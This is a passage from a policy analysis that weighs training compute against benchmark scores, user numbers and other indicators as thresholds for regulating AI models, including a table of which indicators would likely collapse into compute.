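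The case for using compute alone depends more on when it is available and how easily a developer can manipulate it than on how well it correlates with capability. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can estimate compute before they can run any benchmarks. User numbers come months after release. A regulator that waits for all three can't impose any duties during training, when the developer could still change its plans or improve its security.

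Compute is also harder to disguise than test performance or user numbers. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and cloud providers and suppliers have their own records of it. A developer could make a model perform worse on tests than it can, or divide its users among several slightly different models. Benchmark indices also need maintenance. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two models that fix its scale as it adds new models and benchmarks, so a legal cut-off based on such an index would need rules for handling changes in the scale.

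However, a compute threshold makes predictable mistakes. It misses efficient new models, distilled models and small models with very many users, and it catches old models that newer, smaller ones have overtaken. An extra indicator can still be useful when it correlates highly with compute over the whole sample, if it correctly identifies some such exceptions, as substitutability does for State Street and BNY.

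By this standard, some indicators look more useful than others. There is no official score to test, so the assessments below are inferences from the studies of benchmarks and from how developers train and sell models.

| Indicator | Would it probably collapse into compute? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training tokens | Yes, for dense models | Their product determines compute |
| Average of general benchmarks | Mostly, across models of very different sizes; much less among similar ones | Efficiency matters more when compute varies less |
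| Knowledge useful for building weapons | Partly | It tends to rise with general capability |
| A specialised skill, such as protein design | No | Developers can train for it separately |
| Autonomy and access to tools | Probably not | They depend partly on how the developer sets up the model |
| Types of input and output | No | They are design choices |
| Number of users | No | It depends on price, distribution and which model the provider serves |

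The entry on weapons knowledge relies on Ren and colleagues, who found that more capable models did worse on tests that give higher scores for lacking such knowledge. They also found that about half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely related to general capability, while measures of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) were much less so. They could not predict from a benchmark's name or purpose how closely it would be related to capability. A regulator would therefore have to measure this relationship for each indicator it considered, and measure it again among models with similar compute, where the decisions are hardest.

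General benchmark averages are the most difficult case because they overlap heavily with compute in the published samples, but would also reclassify any model that reaches frontier capability with a fraction of the usual compute. The EU defines its category by capability, so an average of benchmarks would correct some of the errors that come from classifying general models by compute. This would not help with highly specialised models, which Epoch AI says may get low scores on its index.
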